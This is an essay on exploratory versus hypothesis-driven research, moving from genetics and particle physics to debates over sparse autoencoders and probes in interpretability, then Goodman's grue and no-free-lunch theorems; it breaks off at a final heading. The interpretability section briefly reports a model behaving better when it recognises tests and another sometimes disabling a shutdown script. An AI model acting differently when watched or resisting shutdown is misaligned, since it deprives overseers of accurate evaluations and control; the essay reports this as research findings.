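She gives no figures, but the yeast studies supply some. Suppose that 800 of about 6,000 yeast genes follow the cell cycle, and that a biologist can track one gene per trial. Picking genes at random, the biologist needs 7.5 trials on average to find one that does. If a theory makes half the guesses right, the average falls to two, which saves almost three-quarters of the trials. A microarray covers all 6,000 genes in a single trial, so guessing which gene to look at saves no trials.

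A wide instrument spares the experimenter from choosing what to measure, but it has a drawback that Franklin leaves out: she has much more to check afterwards. If the test for rhythm wrongly passes 5 per cent of the genes that have none, a biologist who tests one gene runs a small risk of a single mistake. The survey covers 5,200 genes without a rhythm, so it would wrongly pass about 260 of them. Geneticists who scan whole genomes for disease genes set very strict standards for the same reason.

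The two totals are not quite comparable either. Franklin says the older studies found about 100 genes and also explained how the cell regulates them. Spellman's group found 800 genes and had a good lead on their regulation. They compared the genes' promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene, found similarities, and later proposed that these explain why groups of genes act together. They put the data on a website, and other laboratories used them to study questions the original group had never considered.

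Franklin's argument still leaves a role for hypotheses when biologists use wide instruments. She expected that once they had mapped a system well enough to model it in detail, they might have to use even wide instruments to test the models, though in 2005 she knew of no such use. Border and colleagues later came close when they used a very large genetic data set to test the old candidate genes for depression, which they had named beforehand.

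### How much theory an explorer can have

Brain research is hard to reconcile with Franklin's account, which suggests that an experiment stops being exploratory once a local theory directs it. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a researcher sends pulses of current through a coil held near the head. The changing magnetic field induces a current in the brain tissue underneath, and this current can excite or inhibit nerve cells.

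In 1999 Menkes and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation to test a theory that in depression the left frontal lobe is underactive compared with the right. They predicted that slow pulses, which inhibit activity, would relieve symptoms if applied on the right, and the patients' scores improved. In 2009 Levkovitz and colleagues stimulated deeper parts of the prefrontal cortex in depressed patients, using four combinations of coil and intensity, and rated the symptoms before and after. They did not predict which combination would work best, but looked for factors that went with improvement so that others could test them later.

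Levkovitz's group called their study exploratory, which seems right, but they did have a local theory. Earlier research had led them to believe that this region of the brain has something to do with depression. They used that belief to decide where to aim the pulses and did not try to test it. Philosophers call an assumption used this way an auxiliary hypothesis. A philosopher of neuroscience has concluded that whether an experiment is exploratory depends on how its designers use their theories, not on whether those theories are local or general.

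That seems correct as a description of what scientists call exploratory. It also means that an experiment can be exploratory without being hypothesis-free, since Levkovitz's study had a hypothesis about its particular object but did not test it. Franklin had already conceded part of the point, writing that when scientists know little about a system, their hypotheses are so general that an experiment guided by them still leaves many outcomes open. An experiment would then be more or less exploratory depending on how much its hypothesis leaves undecided.

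Elliott found still more variety in research on the dangers of nanoparticles, which are particles up to about 100 billionths of a metre across. In 2005 a group led by Gunter Oberdörster proposed screening them by measuring more than a dozen properties of each kind, including size, shape, surface charge, crystal structure and how the particles had been stored, and then looking for effects in many tissues and in live animals. The screening had to be this broad because toxicologists could not rely on their usual expectation that harm increases with the mass of a substance that someone takes in. A smaller mass of nanoparticles can do as much harm or more if its total surface area is larger.

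Geometry explains why the surface can grow while the mass falls. A sphere of diameter d has surface πd² and volume πd³/6. For a material of density ρ, the surface per unit of mass is therefore

πd² / (ρπd³/6) = 6/(ρd).

Particles a tenth as wide have ten times as much surface area for the same mass, so a dose with a fifth of the mass would still have twice the surface area. This geometry does not show that surface area causes the harm, and the purpose of the plan was to find out which properties predict it.

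Elliott concludes that theory can play several roles in exploration. It may be almost absent, as in Dufay's work, or provide background, as in Spellman's. In the nanoparticle research the old rule served as a foil, because the researchers wanted to see exactly where it breaks down. Elliott also sorts exploratory experiments by their aim and by their method of variation, but he thinks none of them aims to test a theory.

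Karaca rejects even this. His example is ATLAS, one of the two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider that found the Higgs boson in 2012. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, had predicted the Higgs. The physicists wanted to test that prediction, test proposed extensions of the model, and notice anything that nobody had predicted.

The physicists could keep only a tiny share of the collisions. In the first years they stored about 200 of some 40 million events a second, or one in 200,000. Their selection rules, which they call the trigger menu, came largely from the theories they were testing. For instance, the Standard Model implies that a Higgs boson can decay into two photons. One rule therefore keeps events with at least two isolated photons that each carry 20 GeV or more away from the beam. (A GeV is a unit of energy, slightly more than the energy in the mass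 of a proton.)

Other rules did not depend on any particular prediction. One rule kept any event with at least 200 GeV of missing transverse energy, whatever might have carried the energy away. There were too many low-energy events to store, so the physicists kept only a set fraction of them in case something new appeared there.

Karaca calls a procedure exploratory if it widens the range of results that an experiment can produce. By this standard the trigger menu is exploratory, although the physicists needed the theories under test to write it. He adds that no single theory dictated the menu. The physicists tried to cover as many possibilities as the storage allowed, and they used each theory to decide which signs to look for. On a smaller scale, experimenters at Fermilab redesigned their detector after hearing about neutral currents. In both cases an additional theory allowed the experimenters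 to record more.

### What exploration adds as evidence

Karaca's definition may be too broad. The physicist Pierre-Hugues Beauchemin and the philosopher Kent Staley point out in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* that raising the beam energy or extending a run would also widen the range of possible results. It is also unclear what should count as one experiment. By June 2021, physicists at ATLAS had submitted a thousand papers on its collision data, answering many separate questions.

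Beauchemin and Staley were mainly responding to a more general objection from Jutta Schickore, who studies the history and philosophy of experiment. In 2016 she argued that the literature on exploration had shown the need for better ways to describe experiments but had not met it. She noted that Steinle and Burian use one name for quite different things, forming new concepts and checking one technique with others. More seriously, a follower of Popper can accept every case study and still say that exploration helps scientists arrive at concepts and hypotheses, but only tests give them reason to believe anything. If exploration produces knowledge in some other way, its defenders ought to explain how.

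Steinle answers that scientists need stable concepts before they can state a theory, and that forming these concepts takes long and complicated work. He thinks separating discovery from justification does not help us understand this work. Beauchemin and Staley sympathise but think he doesn't explain what entitles scientists to rely on the results.

When Dufay rearranged the bodies around his apparatus and still saw repulsion, he was exploring what affects it and also answering the critics who thought that neighbouring bodies produced it. Beauchemin and Staley make the same point about modern physics. Physicists vary conditions both to find a pattern and to make sure that it is real, and the same variations often do both. But a follower of Popper can still call each of Dufay's rearrangements a small test of the claim that neighbouring bodies were responsible.

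Beauchemin and Staley therefore look at the purpose of a whole inquiry, using two kinds of search for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider as examples. In a targeted search, physicists start with one proposed extension of the Standard Model, simulate what its new particle would do in the detector, and select events by the criteria that give them the best chance of seeing it. In a signature-based search, they choose a type of event that the detector measures well and look for any excess over what the Standard Model predicts. For example, they may take events with two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and look for a bump in the distribution of the jets' combined mass.

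Beauchemin and Staley find that neither the procedures nor the amount of theory involved reliably distinguishes signature-based searches from targeted ones. Physicists use the same recorded events, the same kinds of simulation and the same statistics for both. The signature-based scan of two-jet events closely resembles the targeted search for the Higgs in two-photon events, which was based on a definite theory. Physicists also use theories of new particles in signature-based searches, to decide which types of event are worth scanning and to identify gaps that the targeted searches have left. When a signature-based search finds nothing, they report which theories the result makes less likely.

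They have a statistical reason for limiting what they scan. Suppose that an excess of a certain size would occur by chance in 0.135 per cent of cases, which physicists call a three-sigma effect. If they look in 100 independent places, the probability of at least one such excess is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

A result that would be striking in one place chosen beforehand is unremarkable when it turns up somewhere among 100 places searched. A theory that narrows the search therefore makes a real signal easier to recognise.

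According to Beauchemin and Staley, targeted and signature-based searches differ in how they weigh two errors, claiming a false discovery and missing a real one. Physicists who run a targeted search know what their particle would look like, so they can closely control the risk of a false discovery. If they find nothing, they can say with some precision which versions of the theory are excluded. Physicists who run a signature-based search worry more about missing a real discovery. If they find nothing, they can usually say less about any single theory, but they have reason to think that a new signal in that type of event, even one no theorist had imagined, would have shown up. These two arguments need different support, which someone who considers only whether a prediction has failed will overlook.

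This is a good account of the value of a negative result from an open search. It is less convincing as an answer to Schickore, because physicists in a signature-based search have a background theory, even though they have no local theory about a new particle. They compare their counts with precise predictions from the Standard Model. A large enough excess would count against the Standard Model, and Popper would have called that a test. Dufay had nothing so exact, so the particle search cannot show how exploration justifies belief where there is no theory to contradict.

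The yeast survey is a better reply to the follower of Popper, though the philosophers do not use it this way. In 1986 Hereford's group wrote that "only a small number" of genes in organisms like yeast follow the cell cycle. On that view, it made sense to study known cases such as histones, since a random search would be pointless. Spellman's group did not set out to test this belief, but it would have looked right if they had found few genes beyond the 100 already known. They listed 800, and even the strict count from 2001 is more than twice the old total. Popper wanted evidence to come from serious attempts at refutation. The survey put the belief at risk without such an attempt, and the result counts against it just as much as if someone had tried to refute it.

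## Open-ended and targeted study of neural networks: the case for each

At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists can search the same recorded collisions for one predicted particle or for anything unusual. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks can similarly use a linear probe to look for one concept in the activations, or read through the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Since 2025 they have argued about what each tool is good for and how much time to spend on it.

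### The streetlight argument

Open-ended search can reveal things in a neural network that researchers would not think to look for. A probe needs a named concept and labelled examples, so a researcher who relies on probes looks only for what she already suspects. If a network has learned to do something that nobody has imagined, nobody will have collected examples of it or trained a probe to detect it.

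Labelled examples can also be too narrow. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a 2024 essay, describes a hypothetical researcher who collects cases in which a network strategically deceived somebody, finds a direction in the activations that distinguishes them, and uses it to detect deception. If the deception came from a more general feature related to power dynamics, the detector would miss other deceptions with the same origin. She could have monitored the network's own features instead if she had known which ones were active.

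Some researchers hoped for much more than a few unexpected finds. They proposed to "enumerate over all the features" of a network and check whether each one is safe, an idea that *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces to two earlier texts, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*. Nobody can test a chatbot on every message it might receive, but someone with a complete list of what the network can represent could search that list for anything related to, say, deceiving users. The plan works only if the list is complete, because a missing feature could be the dangerous one.

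Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, reported in May that sparse autoencoders worked on a large commercial model, eight months after its researchers had tried them on a tiny one-layer network. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks many people, maybe most, were excited about sparse autoencoders because they saw them as a step towards "enumerative safety". Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that people had hoped the method would find unanticipated things, represent each one crisply, and ideally produce a complete list. His team had tested the hopes for crispness and completeness and was disappointed. He still thought the method was promising for finding unanticipated things, but considered that a weaker claim on its own.

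Peng and colleagues defend the weaker claim. They distinguish acting on known concepts, as with a probe, from discovering unknown ones. In *Position* (2026), the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they explain that an "unknown" concept can be a familiar one. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that surprise in a headline predicts how many people will click on it. An open search of this kind is more like the yeast survey, which identified which known genes follow the cell cycle, than like Dufay's work, which produced a new concept.

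### A rhyme and a sum

Peng and colleagues take some of their best examples from a 2025 study of language models by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. In one case, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "starving rabbit". A language model produces text one small piece at a time, so it could have begun the second line without having chosen a rhyme and found one at the end. But just after the first line, before the model had produced any of the second, Lindsey and colleagues found an active latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit". The model had apparently chosen the rhyme first and then written a line that led up to it. Interventions on the model's internal activity supported this reading.

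In another case the model added 36 and 59. One active latent represented additions of roughly 40 and roughly 50, and another represented a last digit of 5. The model seems to have estimated the size of the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two into 95, whereas someone adding on paper works from right to left and carries the one.

Lindsey and colleagues began with a question, how the model makes the second line rhyme, and improvising and planning were both obvious possible answers. Somebody who suspected planning could have trained a probe to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the end of the first. Probes could therefore have found whatever the open search found. The advantage of the open search is that it found features hardly anyone would have thought to build a probe for, such as "about 40 plus about 50".

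Other findings are stranger. Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig compared two sizes of the same language model and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Rajiv Movva and colleagues examined the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, and found that the people comparing replies often preferred toxic ones and tended to reject those that stressed environmental sustainability. A developer could have tested for either preference, but probably wouldn't have thought to test for the one about sustainability.

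Peng and colleagues also explain why a tool that does badly with known concepts might do well at discovery. A sparse autoencoder offers a list of concepts long enough to include precise ones and short enough to search. Precision matters because a latent that responded to all animals would not have shown that the model had already chosen "rabbit". Reliability matters less, since a latent that misses half the headlines about protests can still give a researcher the idea that protests attract readers. She can label the headlines herself, or have a language model do it, and test the idea without the latent. If she used the latent to detect protests, every headline it missed would be an error in her result.

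### When researchers know what they want

The evidence for targeted methods comes mostly from direct comparisons on known concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) reasoned that if latents match the concepts a network uses, a classifier built from a few latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the data. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They then ran the texts through Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations on the last word or part of a word.

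To build a probe from latents, they gave each latent i the score

dᵢ = | average of zᵢ over the "yes" examples − average of zᵢ over the "no" examples |

where zᵢ is how strongly the latent responds. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the highest scores and trained a simple classifier on those. For comparison they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, including the linear probe, on the activations themselves. They measured success by the probability that a classifier rates a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect classifier.

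Anyone who tries many sparse autoencoders and reports the best result on the test data will find some successes by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task by its score on separate validation data, and only then looked at the test data. They did this with and without latent-based probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, a latent-based probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without those probes. An extra option can make results worse because it may score best on the validation data by chance.

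Latents should help most when data are poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as one in twenty, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. None of these changes gave latents a meaningful advantage on average. In eight further tasks, they trained the probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as text in a different language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The latent-based probes often did worse than the linear probe, possibly because they relied on accidental differences between the two sets of training texts. For example, the eight most informative latents in a probe for the phrase "living room" included one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments, which presumably had no real connection to the phrase.

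Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. To steer a network, a researcher changes its activations while it runs, so that its output expresses a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts for each task and took them from the descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents, which should have favoured the autoencoders. For each concept they gathered 144 training examples, half of them texts that a language model had written to include it. The simplest of the targeted methods subtracts one average from another:

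w = average activations with the concept − average activations without it.

To detect the concept in a new text, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. To steer the model, she adds a multiple of w to the activations.

A language model scored each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), answered the instruction (r) and read fluently (f). Wu and colleagues combined the scores as a harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/r + 1/f), and set the result to 0 if any score was 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a reply that mentions the bridge in every sentence and ignores the question scores 0. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). The difference of averages was among the best methods for detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either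 steering or detection.

Peng and colleagues find these results unsurprising. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so prompting them is hard to beat. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so a classifier trained on its latents has less information than a linear probe trained directly on the activations.

Steering with latents has improved since. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) nearly matched LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark by using supervision to choose and describe the latents. Part of the earlier failure therefore probably came from badly chosen or badly described latents. But the open search was meant to work without supervision, so their result strengthens the case for sparse autoencoders as a targeted tool and does little to support the streetlight argument.

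### Google DeepMind changes course

Nanda's team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 it reported its own test of them. To detect users asking a chatbot for help with something harmful, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on one set of harmful and harmless requests. They tested the probes on other sets with new jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording that get a chatbot to drop its safeguards. They also included requests that only look harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

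They expected classifiers that used only a few latents to cope better with the new requests. Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on both old and new requests. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on the new requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

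Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept that the network has, or whether the network has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe had combined many others. They decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They also based the decision on results from Kantamneni and colleagues, but Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two groups' opinions are not wholly independent.

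Peng and colleagues point out that the main negative results all concern known concepts. But both studies also made a small discovery, which complicates this defence. Smith and colleagues learned from their latents that their harmful and harmless requests differed in irrelevant ways that nobody had named in advance, such as how often they ended in brackets, and they corrected the data before training the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to expose accidental patterns and poor data, but then found that simple methods without an autoencoder could do about as well. So the open question is whether sparse autoencoders discover more than simpler methods would. Movva and colleagues report that they do when the aim is to find which concepts in a text predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline.

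In December 2025 the DeepMind team went further and gave up the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its guiding aim. It chose instead to judge research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests that researchers can run on today's models to track progress towards a real goal, such as catching a model that hides its intentions. The team still recommended that researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then show that what they have learned helps with some task.

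Researchers may choose the task after they have the insight. Popper would not have objected, provided they did not yet know how the task would turn out. But if they try one task after another until something works, the success is weak evidence, like a single bump in a particle search that looked in a hundred places.

The team's leading example concerned Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Lindsey's team took a vector that represented the concept of being under evaluation and subtracted it from the activations, which steers the model away from that concept. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

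The 8 per cent was measured in an altered model, and a large enough change to the activations might cause bad behaviour by itself. To attribute the increase to the model's awareness of tests, researchers need to know that equally large changes in unrelated directions do not produce it. Even so, the case supports targeted work, because the researchers named a concept, intervened on it and obtained a number that could have stayed at zero. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

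But Lindsey's group does not usually work in the order the DeepMind team recommends. By the DeepMind team's account, the group starts from an interesting question or behaviour and freely tries latents, probes and steering until it understands what is going on. It uses objective tasks mainly to confirm the result and is wary of relying on them earlier. The example is therefore better evidence for testing at the end of an investigation than for fixing the task at the start.

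The DeepMind team itself learned a good deal about one model's behaviour without looking inside the network. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, that it would shut down when it asked for the next maths problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. After reading the model's written reasoning, they suspected that it could not reconcile the orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

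### Replies to the pragmatists

One critic made the general objection that the new policy's emphasis on planning for impact steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. The history of exploratory experiments gives his view some support, since Dufay could not have said what use a second kind of electricity would be.

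But Newton and Darwin are remembered because they succeeded. Their examples don't show how many curious people found nothing, just as the portraits of rescued sailors in Bacon's temple don't show how many drowned. Deciding how much research to leave unplanned would require counting the failures as well. The DeepMind team agreed that some of the field should follow curiosity alone, though its members disagreed about how much. The team thought that researchers already did more curiosity-driven work than its value justified, because they enjoy it.

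Another critic worried about how researchers would measure progress. A method can improve a score without teaching anyone how the network works, and a real insight can fail to beat a simple baseline. The critic expected researchers who judged their work by both score and understanding to favor the score, because it is easier to read. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this by allowing proxy tasks that measure understanding, such as testing a prediction that follows from an interpretation and could turn out false. This is a reasonable safeguard for insights that soon lead to a prediction, but it helps less with the slow formation of concepts that Steinle described.

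Marks raised a different objection, which does not fit the division between known and unknown concepts. He guessed that about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability lies in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He expected most of the rest to come from cases where researchers can name what worries them but cannot collect data that isolate it. For instance, people may reward a model for correct answers without being able to tell whether it gives the answer it takes to be true or the one it expects them to believe. If the two answers agree in every example people can check, nobody can label examples of the difference to train a probe in the usual way.

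Marks had worked on a simpler case, a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and wrongly relies on gender. A researcher who reads the descriptions of its latents can remove the ones about gender, even if gender and profession are perfectly correlated in her data. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought. Someone also asked him whether the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. His answer, an informal guess of 35 per cent, shows that someone can value sparse autoencoders without basing the argument for them on unknown concepts.

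Marks also disputed what the failed probes had shown, because he thought that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. One commenter went further, arguing that a network may have its own version of a concept, close to the human one but not identical. A probe trained on human labels would find the human version, but predicting the network's behaviour requires the network's version. This is a good reason not to read too much into comparisons on human-labelled tasks. The argument would be more convincing if researchers showed that latents predict a network's behaviour better than probes do, an experiment the commenter proposed but had not run.

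The streetlight argument also applies to the people who make it. Joseph Bloom, who works on sparse autoencoders, said he half agreed when told that mainstream AI safety researchers inevitably search where the light is good. He thought that parts of interpretability come closer to the hard problems, but that many newcomers don't understand those problems well enough to notice the effect. For example, in Smith and colleagues' test, a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, while the best single latent in the original autoencoder did much worse. A latent came close only after further training on chats, and only in some cases. A researcher who read only the original latents might have concluded that the network had little information about harmful intent.

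By late 2026 the two sides agree more than their disputes suggest. Peng and colleagues now stress that sparse autoencoders may prove useful for known concepts too. The DeepMind team calls them powerful for unsupervised discovery, and recommends building a data set when there is something specific to study. Smith and Nanda also co-wrote *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses latents to search large collections of text, for example for unexpected behaviour by language models. They prefer this to having a language model label every text, which is expensive and sensitive to the wording of the request.

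Researchers still disagree about how valuable discovery is and which tool does it best. One member of the DeepMind team saw sparse autoencoders as one unsupervised technique among others, comparable to clustering, and doubted that they reveal the directions a network uses. Newer tools use a language model trained to describe another network's activations in words, which lets researchers ask open questions without a fixed list of latents. One such tool may describe things that the activations do not contain, its developers warn.

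### What it costs to read a network

Franklin argued that a hypothesis saves work when measurements are expensive, and that wide instruments, which take many measurements at once, remove this advantage. By that reasoning, people who study neural networks should explore, because they can measure their subject more widely than any biologist can. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight and activation of a network and follow each step of its training. They think networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because researchers lack access to them.

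But the genes on a microarray already have names, so a formula can pick out 800 of 6,000 without anyone studying the curves one by one. Somebody has to name each latent. One of the autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used has about 131,000 latents. If a person needed five minutes to read the texts that activate a latent and decide what they have in common, the whole set would take almost 11,000 hours, or more than five working years. Language models now write most of these descriptions cheaply, but somebody still has to find out which ones are wrong.

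Starting with a definite question or hypothesis no longer saves measurements in this field, but it still greatly reduces the work of interpretation. A researcher who only wants to know what is active at the end of the first line of a couplet has about 114 latents to read, which would take her nine and a half hours. Naming the concept reduces the work further. Wu and colleagues paid less than 0.006 cents for each example that a language model wrote, so 144 examples would cost less than a cent.

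Because each test takes so little compute, a researcher could run thousands of them and turn a targeted method into a kind of survey. Wu and colleagues released collections of concept directions on the scale of a sparse autoencoder. Someone still has to supply the list of concepts, however. The concepts in their benchmark came from sparse autoencoders, so the targeted methods did better on concepts that an open search had proposed.

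The comparison with microarrays fails in other ways too. The same design of slide works for any culture of yeast, but an autoencoder fits one part of one network. Even with autoencoders that Google had trained on the chat version of Gemma, Smith and colleagues got better results after training them further on real chats. Genes exist whether or not anybody makes a slide, whereas the designer of an autoencoder chooses the number of latents and can split the same activations into 16,000 parts or a million. A slide stays dark if the sample contains no RNA, but *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, look about as interpretable as latents from trained networks.

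## Whether anything can be learned from data without assumptions

In the strictest sense, "hypothesis-free" discovery would mean choosing nothing in advance, not even the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder, and learning only what the data alone determine. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to think this impossible in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954).

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before some future date, such as 1 January 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. Someone who concludes that all emeralds are grue will expect an emerald first dug up in 2051 to be blue. The two generalisations fit the existing evidence equally well but predict different colours for that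 emerald.

"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the words a person starts with. Suppose "bleen" applies to blue things examined before 2050 and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, and would find our word just as odd. Goodman thought people extend "green" to new cases because they have so often used it in earlier predictions. That may be a good reason, but observing emeralds does not provide it.

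In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) draw the general lesson that past data always contain several patterns, which people could extend in incompatible ways. Advice to extend the pattern is therefore empty until somebody says which one. Popper had made the related point that the makers of his induction machine must decide which things count as alike. Goodman's example shows that this decision can change what the machine predicts.

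### Eight functions

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results that express a similar worry mathematically. Suppose a problem has three possible inputs, A, B and C, and the right answer for each is yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign the answers, and each is a function. A learning program is given the answers for A and B and has to predict the answer for C. Two functions fit those answers, one with yes for C and one with no.

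One program, the copier, predicts whichever answer appeared twice in its data, or yes if yes and no each appeared once. Another, the contrarian, always predicts the opposite of the copier.

| A | B | C | Copier's prediction for C | Contrarian's prediction for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| yes | no | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
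| yes | no | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Each program is right for four of the eight functions. Any other program would also average 50 per cent on the unseen input across all eight, because whatever it predicts after seeing A and B is right for one of the two remaining functions and wrong for the other.

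Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that all prediction rules have the same distribution of errors across possible histories, as well as the same average. In their example, someone predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

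Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This includes cross-validation, in which a researcher compares several methods on held-out data and keeps the best. On Wolpert's reading, keeping the best method has no more formal justification than keeping the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the point to people. A scientist who always chooses hypotheses with a fixed set of methods is in effect a learning algorithm, so the theorems give no prior reason to prefer her hypotheses to a rival's.

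The argument depends on counting all eight functions equally. If they are equally likely, the answer for C is a fair coin toss whatever the answers for A and B were, so nobody could learn anything in such a world. Now suppose that the two functions that give the same answer everywhere have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. The copier is right for both constant functions and for two of the others, so its chance of success is

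1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3,

and the contrarian's is 1/3. A mild tilt towards regularity is enough to separate them. The 2020 paper has a general formula for this, an inner product of two lists of numbers with one entry for every possible function. In effect, a learner does well to the extent that the functions it favours are the ones that actually occur.

Wolpert thought that anyone who claims some functions are more likely than others must justify the claim. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must justify weighting them all equally, and that he has not done so. Their argument is stronger, since "every function is equally likely" is itself a strong assumption about the world. But they keep a weaker version of the no-free-lunch theorem that needs no weights. For any rule that makes predictions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another rule does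 well. For example, if the answers run yes, yes, no, a rule that predicts the third answer by repeating the first two fails, and a rule that predicts the opposite succeeds. So no learner can succeed in every situation without assumptions.

### When more data cannot help

Waiting until 2050 will show whether emeralds are green or grue, and the copier will eventually receive the answer for C. But some rival accounts agree on all possible data, so waiting can't decide between them.

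Suppose that a programmer makes pictures of a ball. For each picture she draws two numbers, z₁ for the ball's size and z₂ for its brightness, independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1. A second programmer rotates the pair by 45 degrees and works with

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The variance of each new number is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since the two are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The second programmer could therefore sample w₁ and w₂ directly from the same bell curve, rotate them back and draw the ball. She would produce the same pictures with the same probabilities as the first, but each of her numbers mixes size and brightness. A method given only the pictures cannot tell the programmers apart, even with infinitely many pictures.

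Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that whenever two or more independent sources produce the data, infinitely many other sets of independent sources would produce the same data while thoroughly mixing the original ones. A method that has only the data and no assumptions about the sources therefore cannot learn a "disentangled" representation, in which each number stands for one real source of variation.

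Such a theorem leaves open whether the networks people use happen to favour natural sources such as size. Locatello and colleagues tested this on seven sets of images whose makers had recorded the sources, such as an object's shape and position. They trained more than 12,000 networks using six methods proposed for separating sources without labels. Each network compressed an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilt it, under a penalty meant to make the numbers vary independently. The researchers then scored how well each number matched one of the recorded sources.

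The choice of method explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores, and the method and the strength of its penalty together explained about 59 per cent. The rest came from the random numbers used in training, so a worse method could outscore a better one by chance. Some networks separated the sources well, but nobody could reliably identify those networks without the records, and settings that worked well on one set of images and one measure were little better than chance on another. The researchers also found no clear sign that better separation helped networks learn later tasks from fewer examples.

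An extra assumption can decide between the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rely on the assumption of sparsity. Suppose that the sources are usually zero and rarely active together. A typical data point is then (1, 0), with only the first source active. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of the absolute values from 1 to 1.41. A method that penalizes large sums will therefore select the original description.

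The preference helps only if the sources really are sparse. For the two programmers' bell curves, the sum of the absolute values averages 2√(2/π), or about 1.60, at every angle of rotation, so the preference cannot favor any angle. Given a limited number of pictures, the method would still pick an angle, because chance would make one sum slightly smaller than the others. Another assumption also works. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if independent sources are mixed linearly and at most one of them is normal, a method can recover them, apart from their order and scale. In both cases the researcher needs to know something about the sources that is not in the pictures of the ball.

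### The theory-free ideal

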